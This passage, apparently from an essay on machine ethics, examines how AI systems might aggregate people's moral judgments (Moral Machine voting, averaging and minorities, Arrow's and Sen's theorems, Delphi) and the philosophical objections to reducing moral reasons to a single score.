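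The match with the voters is doubtful because the program had to fit 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with ten features and known voter preferences, the predicted winner matched the true one in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also cite later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

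They prove that most common voting rules produce the same winner once a single averaged model stands in for everyone, and they take this to settle which rule to use. But the rules agree only because the averaging has already removed the differences between voters. In Ann, Ben and Carla's case, a majority vote and an average give opposite results, and the theorem doesn't show which is fairer.

The program was a proof of concept, and some of its designers moved on to a smaller problem. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, to build a system that helps decide which organisations receive donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the work well. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

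### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) ask how the averaging method treats people who disagree with most of the population. They imagine a majority and a minority, each made up of people with identical weights. To stop anyone gaining influence through large weights, as Carla did, they scale every voter's list of weights to the same length, so that only its direction matters. The angle between the two groups' directions measures their disagreement. At 0° they agree about every case, at 90° about half, and at 180° about none.

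If both groups report their views honestly, the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

share = angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

The formula gives these results for a minority that makes up 30% of the population.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

A 30% minority always gets less than 30% of the influence, and its share shrinks the more it disagrees with the majority. When the two groups want nearly opposite things, their weights mostly cancel out, and what remains points almost exactly in the majority's direction.

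Dishonest reporting makes matters worse, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that moves the average exactly onto its own true view. For example, if the 30% minority is at 90° to the majority, the majority can win every disputed case by tilting its report about 25° away from the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in every pure-strategy equilibrium, where each group has settled on one report and neither can gain by changing it. If a 30% minority is more than about 155° from the majority, no such equilibrium exists, so whatever the two groups report, at least one can gain by changing its report.

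This part of the analysis assumes that people know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to make such calculations because their answers did not affect real cars, but they would have a reason if the vote set the rules for real traffic. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate, because each gains by exaggerating in the same way.

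Feffer and colleagues consider other methods. Taking the median of each weight separately removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every disputed case even if everyone is honest. A random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's weights, also removes the incentive and gives the minority a proportional chance of winning, but it ignores everyone else. If the designer draws a new person for each case, a 30% minority wins about 30% of the disputes. If the designer draws once and installs that person's weights in every car, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none.

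Economists have long disliked this method for major decisions because it leaves so much to chance. Feffer and colleagues describe its advantages but do not recommend it for cars. They doubt that any better formula would be enough on its own, and they want people to have ways to debate and reconcile their values as well as vote.

### Adding benefits or multiplying them

Averaging people's scores picks the same winner as adding them up. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people think adding is the right way to reach a compromise. They compared two rules. The utilitarian sum multiplies each group's benefit by the group's size and adds the results. The Nash product raises each group's benefit to the power of its size and multiplies the results. When the groups are the same size, the first rule amounts to adding the benefits and the second to multiplying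 them.

Participants read about proposals from a local health department that would affect three equal groups. In one scenario, two of the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit.

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The uneven proposal has the larger sum because it saves more money in total, but the even one has the larger product because a very small benefit to any group greatly reduces the product.

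In each of four versions of the study, Moore and colleagues asked 102 adults in the United States to choose the best compromise among three proposals. The versions differed in the charts participants saw. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, the answers split as follows.

| Charts shown | Nash product's choice | Utilitarian sum's choice | Remaining proposal |
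|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The charts probably did not create the preference, since people favoured the product even when they saw only the chart for the sum. Answers without charts are less reliable. In control cases where the sum and the product led to the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 64% to 76% with charts. Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and a sum with a penalty for inequality, and participants preferred the product's results to those of either rule.

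Multiplying one group's benefits by ten can change the ranking of proposals by sum, but not by Nash product, because every proposal's product grows tenfold. The Nash ranking does depend on the starting point for counting benefits. If every group already receives a $100 subsidy and the calculation includes it, the uneven proposal becomes 101, 201 and 201, with a product of 4,080,501. The even proposal becomes 151 for each group, with a product of 3,442,951, so the uneven proposal now ranks higher. Moore and colleagues counted gains from zero, which is a reasonable choice, but people who disagree about what the groups already deserve may disagree about it.

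The choice of rule matters more often in some datasets than in others. Moore and colleagues give ballpark estimates that the two rules disagree in about 0.7% of cases based on the Moral Machine and about 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against everyday actions. Their participants judged how to divide benefits among groups, and might judge differently if the groups disagreed about right and wrong.

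### What no voting rule can do

Two theorems limit what a better rule can achieve. The first is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 and which Ecoffet and Lehman connected with the weakness of variance voting. It applies to rules that turn any combination of voters' rankings of at least three options into a consistent ranking for the group. If such a rule follows every unanimous preference and ranks each pair of options only by how voters rank that pair, then one voter's preferences always decide the result.

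Suppose three moderators rank the options for the war photograph. The first prefers leaving it up, then adding a warning screen, then removing it. The second prefers the screen, then removal, then leaving it up. The third prefers removal and ranks the screen last, because she thinks hiding the photo behind a screen insults the victim. Two of the three then prefer leaving it up to adding the screen, two prefer the screen to removal, and two prefer removal to leaving it up. Majority voting meets Arrow's conditions here but gives no consistent ranking. Whichever option the platform picks, two of the moderators prefer the same alternative to it.

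Arrow's theorem does not imply that every vote ends like this. If the third moderator had ranked the screen second, it would have beaten both of the other options by two votes to one. When options lie along a line and every voter prefers those nearer their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking. In this form, the theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Noothigattu and colleagues' program uses numerical scores, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the program has to treat one voter's points as comparable with another's, which is why Carla's 20 points outweighed Ann's and Ben's preferences.

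The second theorem, which Amartya Sen published in 1970, concerns personal freedom. Sen requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, such as whether they themselves read a certain book. He proved that no rule can guarantee this, follow unanimous preferences, and identify a best option whatever preferences people have.

Suppose that at most one of two flatmates, Ingrid and Paul, may watch a graphic war film. Ingrid would prefer that nobody watch it, but would rather watch it herself than expose Paul to it. Paul would most like Ingrid to watch it, because he thinks she needs to see it most. His second choice is to watch it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Ingrid has the final say over whether she watches it or nobody does, so "nobody" ranks above "Ingrid watches". Paul has the final say over whether he watches it or nobody does, so "Paul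 watches" ranks above "nobody". But both of them prefer "Ingrid watches" to "Paul watches", so each option ranks below another.

Most people would probably say that Paul's wishes about what Ingrid watches shouldn't count. A designer can exclude such wishes by having the system count only each person's preferences about their own life. But the system then no longer follows everything people agree on, and someone has to decide which preferences qualify. In Mr Johnson's case, for example, another resident's wish to see him sedated might be a concern for her own safety or an intrusion into his treatment.

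### Delphi and pooled training data

Some systems pool people's judgments without an explicit voting rule. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released the best-known example, Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments, many of them from crowdworkers. Delphi is a single network trained on all the judgments together, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues modeled each voter separately before averaging. As a result, nobody can trace one of Delphi's verdicts to particular people or find out how many would have disagreed.

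Zeerak Talat and colleagues soon published a critique objecting that judgments collected from crowdworkers describe what some people think, whereas a program's labels of right and wrong are moral verdicts. Gathering more opinions would still only describe what people think. The critics wanted machine ethics to focus on transparency, democratic values and clear accountability for how people use technology.

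The revised Delphi paper, retitled *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, presents the system as an experiment in modelling people's judgments, which answers the charge that it was offered as a moral authority. The paper acknowledges Delphi's inconsistencies and cultural bias, and proposes combining what a system learns from people with explicit top-down constraints. This proposal accepts much of the criticism, because the constraints have to come from somewhere other than the crowd.

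Delphi and the Moral Machine are now part of the field's history, but pooling people's judgments has become routine. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually train one reward model on everyone's choices. Baum and Slavkovik point out that these developers often do not describe this as social choice.

### Does a vote avoid moral theory?

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide AI alignment. Developers already gather feedback from people who disagree, and they need a procedure to turn it into one model's behaviour. Economists and political scientists working on social choice theory have studied such procedures for decades.

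Baum and Slavkovik object, as Seth Baum did in 2020, that social aggregation only moves the moral choices to where they are harder to see. Designers still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Researchers who combine moral judgments from the Moral Machine and similar systems have made different decisions about whose judgments to count and how to weight them. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every participant equal standing, so countries with more visitors had more influence on the average. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses data from the same website but treats 137 countries as the voters, each with its own fitted weights. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted model matches less than half of the answers it learned from. Both approaches are defensible, but they can give different verdicts, and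 whether people or countries should be the voters cannot be settled from the data.

Measuring moral judgments involves similar choices. The Moral Machine's designers chose the nine factors, and visitors responded only by clicking, so a visitor who thought social status should never matter could not say so. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewers first asked each participant which features of a patient should and should not count, then built the first comparison from two features the participant had called relevant. Participants also gave their reasons, which a click doesn't record. Feffer (2023), in a summary also titled *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, adds that a real car might have options the website never offered, such as alerting the pedestrians.

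Conitzer and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they are hiding moral choices. A developer who ignores social choice theory still aggregates judgments, but without knowing how the procedure behaves. Feffer and colleagues used the mathematics of social choice to find that a 30% minority could win only 4% of its disputes under averaging, which is not obvious from the instruction to "take the average". People who will never agree on a moral theory may also accept a fair procedure, much as voters who lose an election can accept the result.

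The best reply from Baum and Slavkovik's side is that the mathematics shows what is lost under each rule but not which loss is worse. Arrow's theorem, for example, doesn't show which condition to drop. A vote also can't decide who may vote, because someone must first choose the voters for that vote. Animals, young children and future generations cannot take part, so others have to decide whether and how to represent them. People who accept an election they lost usually do so because they think it was fair, which is itself a moral judgment.

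Baum and Slavkovik are right that designers still need moral theory even if they ask the public. But this doesn't count against Conitzer and colleagues' main proposal, since they treat who gives feedback and in what form as part of the problem. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting either, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far a good procedure can justify its results.

Noothigattu and colleagues saw the difficulty in their own data, and they ask whether a car should consider gender and profession in deciding who lives. If a designer keeps those features, the car can favour an executive over a homeless person, but deleting them overrides preferences the public expressed. The researchers suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the public's preferences only where the principles don't settle the matter. Under the German commission's rules, for example, a car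 would have to ignore its passengers' ages. The rules leave open whether it may sacrifice a few people to save many, so that question could go to a vote.

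## What is lost when moral reasons become one score

Noothigattu and colleagues' program gives each outcome of a crash a single number, and most of the other aggregating systems do something similar with their inputs. The objection that aggregation flattens the moral landscape applies mainly to this step. Yaacov does not object to a system representing a moral assessment mathematically, as long as the numbers come from reasoning that people can follow.

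### Many profiles, one total

Suppose a machine scores each option from 0 to 10 for how well it respects people's rights, and again for how much it improves their welfare, then adds the two scores with equal weight. An act that respects rights almost fully but does hardly any good (9, 1) gets the same total, 10, as one that does moderately well on both counts (5, 5). The mapping from score profiles to totals is many-to-one, so nobody can tell from a total of 10 which profile produced it. If the scores are whole numbers, 121 possible profiles share 21 totals. With five values instead of two, 161,051 profiles share 51 totals.

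Changing the weights only changes which profiles get the same score. If rights, the first number in each pair, count double, (9, 1) totals 19 and (5, 5) totals 15, but (9, 1) now ties with (5, 9).

A designer can reduce the loss by storing each profile next to its total, so that an auditor can see the separate scores. But the machine still chooses by the total, which can rule out an option whatever the weights are. Suppose three options have the profiles (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If rights have weight w and welfare has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the compromise (4, 4), although neither of the other options scores higher than it on both values. A compromise can have the highest total under some weights only if its two scores add up to more than 10, which is why (8, 8) could win in the earlier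 example with two moral theories. A rule that maximises the lowest score compares 0, 0 and 4, and selects (4, 4).

Someone who prefers the sum can object that the compromise is wasteful. Tossing a coin between the two extreme options gives an average of 5 on each value, and a machine that faces the same choice every week can alternate between them and do better on both values than if it always compromised. This objection works when the gains and losses even out over time, but not if a score of 0 for rights means that someone is wrongly imprisoned, because respecting rights the next week does not give that person the time back.

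The lowest-score rule loses information too. It ranks (4, 4) and (4, 10) equally, even though the second is far better for welfare and no worse for rights. So a designer who rejects the weighted sum still has to decide which differences the machine may ignore.

### Options that no single scale can rank

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The most obvious argument that such options exist comes from value pluralism, the view, associated with Isaiah Berlin, that there are several basic values. For example, an act that promotes equality and an act that promotes liberty may seem impossible to rank overall.

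Pluralism alone doesn't prove that moral reasons can't be compared, because people often compare very different things without trouble. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Justice and mercy may have no common measure, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket.

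Joseph Raz compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It also applies to moral choices. If a town can spend a bequest on either a hospice or an archive of testimony from a massacre, one extra bed would improve the hospice plan without making it the obvious choice.

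By the same argument, giving each plan a single number cannot reproduce all the judgments. If the hospice plan scores higher than the archive, the machine ranks it as better, and if it scores lower, as worse. If the scores are equal, the extra bed puts the hospice ahead.

Philosophers who reject incommensurability explain these cases in other ways. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, much as "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which plan is better. Chang thinks the options are comparable, but through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly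 worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to the bad one. She thinks such a small difference can't make Mozart comparable with one sculptor but not with the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

The objection to exact single scores holds even if nothing is truly incommensurable, so a designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. If Broome or Chang is right, scores of 7.31 for the hospice and 7.30 for the archive are more precise than the values they represent. Exact scores would fit only if the difficulty came from ignorance, and in that case the machine would probably have no better information than anyone else.

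The false precision may not make the choice itself wrong. Boot (2017) points out that Raz thinks incommensurability is pervasive but that people can still make rationally justified choices. On a view that Amartya Sen calls maximization, it is enough to pick an option that is not worse than any other. A machine that picked the hospice because it scored a hundredth of a point higher would therefore have picked something permissible. Its mistake would be to report that the hospice was the better plan, when the town council could have chosen either plan for reasons of its own.

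Sometimes it is objectionable even to measure two goods on one scale. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks the indignation such offers cause is partly a refusal to put companionship and money on one scale, and that this refusal is part of what it takes to have the relationship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more, since that would mean anyone who took the money acted against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Even so, many people would be uneasy about a care robot that scored a resident's friendships against staff hours, whatever it then decided.

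### Reasons that change one another

A weighted sum also requires each consideration to contribute the same amount whatever else is true. Kagan (1988) calls this the Additive Assumption and criticizes it in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, his target was an argument by James Rachels about two men who want their young cousins dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

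Kagan replies that this follows only if the difference between killing and letting die matters equally in every pair of cases. Someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs were fair tests, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why we should add the factors rather than, say, multiply them.

Consent shows why a moral reason may not have a fixed value that can be added to a score. Suppose a tattoo does 2 points of bodily damage and an amputation does 8, and the person's consent removes the objection to either. If consent is added, it must be worth 2 points in the first case and 8 in the second, whereas multiplying the damage by 0 covers both cases with one rule.

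In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the other way. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it. But if the law wrongly interferes in private life, the act's illegality can be a reason to do it as a protest. A machine that gave lawbreaking a fixed negative weight would count illegality against the act in such a case, when it should count in favor.

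Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives these worries a mathematical form. He starts from John Horty's example, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together may be less of a deterrent than either alone. Keeling considers a runner who should run if it is both hot and wet or if it is neither. Each factor counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and h and r are the weights for heat and rain. The runner should stay home on a hot, dry day, so h − r must be negative. The same is true on a cool, wet day, so r − h must also be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, because each total is the negative of the other.

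He then argues that the model fails in much plainer cases. Sometimes two reasons justify an act only together, and sometimes either is enough. If an act is permissible only when the total is above zero, a weighted sum can represent the "only together" cases but not the "either is enough" cases. If a total of exactly zero is also enough, the reverse is true. Keeling thinks no plausible change to the model avoids this dilemma. As an engineering problem, though, it is easy to fix by moving the pass mark. With weights of 1 and 1, a pass mark of 2 requires both reasons and a pass mark of 0 requires at least one. The designer then has to justify the pass mark, and moving it doesn't solve the runner case.

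Defenders of addition can answer by redescribing the reasons. Heat and rain, they say, matter only because they make running unpleasant, and unpleasantness adds up. Similarly, what counts against a surgeon is wounding someone without consent, not wounding alone. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers the related suspicion that people can always assign values to a thing's parts that add up to the value of the whole. If so, the dispute would only be about how to assign values. He concludes that additivity is significant only when the parts can exist on their own, as a table top can exist without a table.

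Redescription saves the formula but makes the machine harder to build, because someone has to know which combinations of factors need their own entry, and ten yes-or-no factors can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The objection is therefore most damaging to systems that score separate features with fixed weights. A model with a fixed penalty for pedestrians who cross against the signal would apply the same penalty to a toddler as to an adult. The objection is less damaging to MacAskill and colleagues' method, which evaluates the whole act under each theory before adding anything, and to language models, which process a full description and can weigh one detail differently depending on another.

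Dancy would not trust a better formula either. According to a Harvard University handout on his work, he thinks no code captures how an act's features give rise to reasons for and against it, or how those reasons lead to a verdict. The handout's author has argued elsewhere that if neither step can be codified, Dancy no longer has a coherent notion of a reason. In Dancy's own account, an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which cruelty, for example, can matter, much as a competent speaker knows the many uses of "and". A trained network may come closer to this kind of knowledge than a table of weights does, but that is not evidence that its judgments are good.

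### Adding up small benefits

A score can add across people as well as across values, but some philosophers doubt that anyone should add across people at all. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) describes the standard case. Six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people think it obvious that the five should get the drug. Taurek disagrees in *Should the Numbers Count*. He thinks you may save either the five or the one.

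If the one is David, whom he knows and likes, and the five are strangers, Taurek says he might well give David all of the drug. He finds this hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent the greater loss. Someone who believes in that duty could answer that friendship is an exception. Taurek's other argument is more relevant to machines. On the Pomona College reconstruction, he argues that saving more lives could be better only if there were a perspective from which the values of different lives add up, and that there is none. The man who needs the whole dose would hardly agree that giving it to the five was better for him.

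Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, explains Taurek's scepticism about counting lives through a distinction between losses to people, which do not sum, and losses of people, which do, though adding them treats people like objects. Sanders disagrees with Taurek and argues that the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. Taurek has persuaded few philosophers, and Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, notes that even many who reject consequentialism think his scepticism goes too far. A rescue robot that gave saving one victim the same priority as saving five would be hard to defend.

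The worry is much more convincing when the losses are unequal. In a case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once means cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

When moral reasons are added into one score, small losses to enough people will outweigh one person's pain, however small each loss is. Suppose that sparing Jones pain means making television viewers miss a quarter of an hour of a World Cup match. If his pain counts as −1,000 and each viewer's loss as −0.01, the losses of 100,000 viewers equal his pain, and those of any larger audience outweigh it. Cutting each viewer's loss to −0.0001 raises the break-even audience to ten million, which a World Cup match easily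 exceeds.

Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, and no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as Jones's. Unlike Taurek, he lets numbers decide between equally grave losses. A machine can reach both verdicts by comparing the worst-off person under each option, and then the next worst-off whenever there is a tie. In Jones's case, it frees him. In the drug case, the worst-off person dies under either option, so the machine compares the second worst-off, who dies only if the one gets the drug, and it saves the five.

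But this machine would also let a million people lose both legs to save one life, because death is the worse loss for the person who suffers it. Adding up only losses of similar gravity avoids that result, but someone then has to say which losses are similar, and the answer is unstable. If enough lost legs can outweigh a death, and enough lost feet can outweigh the lost legs, then continuing in small steps eventually lets the football outweigh the death.

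### Prohibitions are not heavy weights

The robot that served a salty meal to a man with heart disease showed how a prohibition can be outweighed when it is one term in a sum. Warren Quinn, whose argument appears in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry as Kagan's, gives a reason to think that even a very large penalty is the wrong way to represent a prohibition. Suppose others may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses. When they may not touch him, it is only because they would not gain enough, and his own say plays no part. His body then seems to belong to the community. For it to be his, his refusal has to be able to override other people's greater needs.

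One objection in the entry is that Quinn hasn't shown why rights against harm should have this special force, since people would also have some say over their bodies if rights over the upper half always beat rights over the lower half. This is a fair criticism of where Quinn draws the line, but it doesn't affect his point that a man has no real say if his objection counts only as one more factor against the act.

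Infinite penalties don't work either. If every option carries one, the machine can't rank the options. And any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, as with fanaticism, so a robot could not lift a patient out of bed if doing so posed the slightest risk of breaking the rule.

Putting the prohibition first in a ranking of goals avoids the infinities but can still misrepresent the prohibition. If a robot's first goal is that as few innocent people as possible die by violence, it has to kill one whenever that would stop someone else from killing two. A prohibition on killing normally forbids this, because it concerns what the robot itself does. A veto that rules out killings by the robot before any options are compared has the right structure, but it has its own problems, as Song and Yeung's example of the endangered country showed.

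### Four conditions and the rules that fail them

Baum and Slavkovik try to specify what any acceptable way of combining moral values must do. Their value aggregation function v takes a list of values of any finite length and returns one overall value. They require it to meet at least four conditions.

- **Idempotence:** if the list contains a single value, the function returns that value, so v(x) = x.
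- **Neutrality:** adding a morally neutral value to the list changes nothing.
- **Positive responsiveness:** adding a morally positive value raises the result.
- **Pareto:** replacing one value with another at least as high never lowers the result.

An ordinary sum meets all four conditions if the scale has no upper or lower limit and 0 is neutral. Baum and Slavkovik don't check other familiar rules, such as a plain average. An average violates neutrality, because adding a 0 to a single score of 6 lowers the result from 6 to 3. It also violates positive responsiveness, because adding a positive score of 2 to the 6 lowers the result to 4.

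This would matter in a machine whose options have different numbers of relevant features. Suppose one rescue plan saves a child, worth 9, and another saves the same child and her dog, with the dog worth 3. The averages are 9 and 6, so the machine leaves the dog behind. The problem doesn't come up if a system always averages the same set of inputs. Averages also reduce the effect of double counting, an advantage that the four conditions leave out. A designer who lists "privacy" and "confidentiality" separately may count the same concern twice in a sum, and an average dilutes the extra weight.

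The lowest-score rule fails the same two conditions, since adding a 2 to a list containing only a 6 lowers the result to 2. The conditions still allow compromise, because multiplication satisfies all four as long as every score is above 0 and 1 counts as neutral. With the profiles (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4), the sums are 11, 11 and 8, and the products are 10, 10 and 16, so the compromise, (4, 4), has the highest product but the lowest sum. Baum and Slavkovik's conditions therefore don't settle Kagan's question about addition and multiplication.

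Two of the conditions also conflict, which Baum and Slavkovik do not mention. They suggest that the scale can be an interval such as [0, 1] without loss of generality. On that scale, idempotence requires v(1) = 1. Positive responsiveness then requires that adding another good feature, say one worth 0.2, raise the result above 1. The scale ends at 1, so no function can meet both conditions at the top score.

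A designer can easily resolve this conflict by letting totals exceed the range of the inputs, or by excluding the top score from the scale and using a rule such as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which combines 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.8 and never reaches 1. In practice, though, a system that scores moral quality out of 100 cannot record any improvement to an option that already has 100.

Holists would question positive responsiveness. Enjoying one's work is usually good, but a torturer's enjoyment makes things worse. Baum and Slavkovik's model can handle this case because the function that picks out the relevant factors takes the option and the context into account, so it doesn't list the torturer's enjoyment as a positive value.

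### Rules that return more than a number

Baum and Slavkovik's best answer to the charge of flattening is that aggregation only has to produce enough structure to determine which options are permissible, and this need not be a single number. Different aggregation rules produce quite different outputs for the three options from the start of this section.

| Rule | Result for (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) |
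|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie for first place |
| Highest minimum | (4, 4) wins |
| Rights first, welfare only to break ties | (10, 0) wins |
| Veto on any score below 3 | Only (4, 4) is permissible |
| Any weight on rights from ¼ to ¾ | No option is worse than another |

The last rule keeps both scores and treats one option as better only if it has the higher total under every weight in the range. The resulting ranking is partial, which lets the rule handle the small-improvement argument well. Suppose the hospice plan scores (8, 2) and the archive plan (3, 7), with rights listed first. With a weight of ¼ on rights the totals are 3.5 and 6, and with a weight of ¾ they are 6.5 and 4, so the plans are unranked. Raising (8, 2) to (8.1, 2) improves the hospice plan but still leaves it unranked against the archive. The rule can still rank clear cases. For example,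 (9, 1) beats (0, 2) under every weight in the range. Someone has to choose the range, but a range is easier to defend than an exact weight.

A partial ranking can leave a machine with a worse option than the one it started with. If the machine may take any option that isn't worse than its current one, it could move from (3, 7) to (7, 2) and then to (3, 6), since (7, 2) is unranked against both. It would then have lost a point of welfare and gained nothing. This can't happen to a machine that maximises a single total. One remedy is to have the machine remember the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than them, which is close to Broome's view that choosing law over music also means choosing law over every lesser career in music.

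Unranked options also cause trouble under risk. In a puzzle by Caspar Hare, a coin decides which of two unranked prizes a person gets. Each prize is scored on two values. One bet pays (3, 7) on heads and (8, 2) on tails. The other swaps the prizes and slightly improves both, paying (8.1, 2.1) on heads and (3.1, 7.1) on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two bets pay unranked prizes, so a machine that compares them case by case has no reason to prefer the improved bet. Hare thinks it should take that bet. Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty supports the same choice, because it can average each value separately. The improved bet averages (5.6, 4.6), which is higher on both values than the other bet's (5.5, 4.5).

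A partial ranking answers most of the objection from incommensurability, and a veto answers most of the objection about prohibitions, although a designer must still specify what to veto and what the machine should do when it has vetoed every option. Comparing people one at a time only half solves the conflict between Jones and the viewers. It protects Jones, but no rule in the table fixes how grave one person's loss must be before it no longer matters how many people are on the other side.

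Yaacov's criticism is accurate for systems that reduce everything to one total, but too broad for aggregation as Baum and Slavkovik define it. The IBM system he criticises returns a written answer, which can include considerations that were outweighed. Every machine must eventually take one action rather than another, as a person must. But a more detailed output can record what that action overrode, including anything the machine's owners still owe to the person who lost out.

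None of these rules can capture reasons that change one another, because vectors, vetoes and partial rankings all start from scores already given to separate considerations. If the list contains "amputation, −8" and a separate entry for consent, a partial ranking keeps both entries unchanged, and a veto on grave injury stops the surgeon whether or not the patient agreed. The machine has to consider how consent changes the moral significance of the amputation before it applies any of these rules, when it works out what the considerations are and what each one counts for in this case.

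## Telling an ordinary conflict from a moral dilemma

Yaacov also uses "flattening" for the mistake of treating every moral conflict as a dilemma. Yaacov follows the philosopher Daniel Statman, for whom a dilemma arises only when every available action involves a morally significant loss and no resolution preserves all the legitimate claims. A system that treats an ordinary conflict as a dilemma wastes effort on it. The opposite mistake causes the system to overlook the loss, a failure Yaacov calls moral blindness.

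Researchers often use the word "dilemma" more loosely. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) tested 20 language models on 1,730 "ethical dilemmas", meaning choices between two right options that serve conflicting values. Two language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept those that had the correct format and mentioned both values. In one, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife and can either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

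Yuan and colleagues count urging the brother to confess to his wife as choosing truth over loyalty. But this is close to a compromise, because it gives him a chance to tell her himself. The more consistent models chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time. If many of the scenarios resemble this one, some of that apparent preference for truth may be a preference for compromise.

### Three ways out of a conflict

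Yaacov takes from Statman three ways to resolve a conflict before it becomes a dilemma. One is integration, which means finding a solution that satisfies every claim well enough. In Yaacov's example, a robot nurse cares for one patient who wants a breeze and another who is sensitive to cold. The robot places a quiet fan near the first patient instead of opening the window.

A compromise partly satisfies each claim, for instance by opening the window for ten minutes every hour. Compensation sets one claim aside but fully makes up for it. For example, the robot might keep the window shut and take the patient who is too warm out to the garden for the evening.

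Compensation resolves the conflict only if it fully offsets the loss. An evening in the garden may make up for a stuffy afternoon, but nothing can make up for a patient's death. Compromises can also fall short. Yaacov calls the light sedation in Mr Johnson's case a compromise, but Mr Johnson still receives a drug he is resisting.

If none of these methods works, Yaacov wants the system to compare the reasons and choose the option with the strongest overall support. The prospect of repair still matters here, because even when both options cause serious, irreversible injury, one may end a person's vocation while the other leaves some room for recovery.

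### What the losing claim leaves behind

Even a justified choice can leave something owed to the person who lost out. Philosophers call this a moral remainder, and the idea draws heavily on Bernard Williams's 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency". Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who learns that two of their beliefs can't both be true gives one up and has no reason to miss it, but someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may still regret what they gave up. Similarly, an obligation doesn't disappear when a person has good reason not to act on it.

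Williams's example was Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Williams thought Agamemnon could reasonably feel regret even if he believed he was acting for the best.

Remainders also arise in everyday conflicts. A care robot that has promised to read to a resident at four o'clock should break the promise if someone else falls just before then. It still owes the resident an apology and perhaps a story later. Yaacov wants the system to include these new obligations in its later reasoning, so it has to record whose claim it overrode and why.

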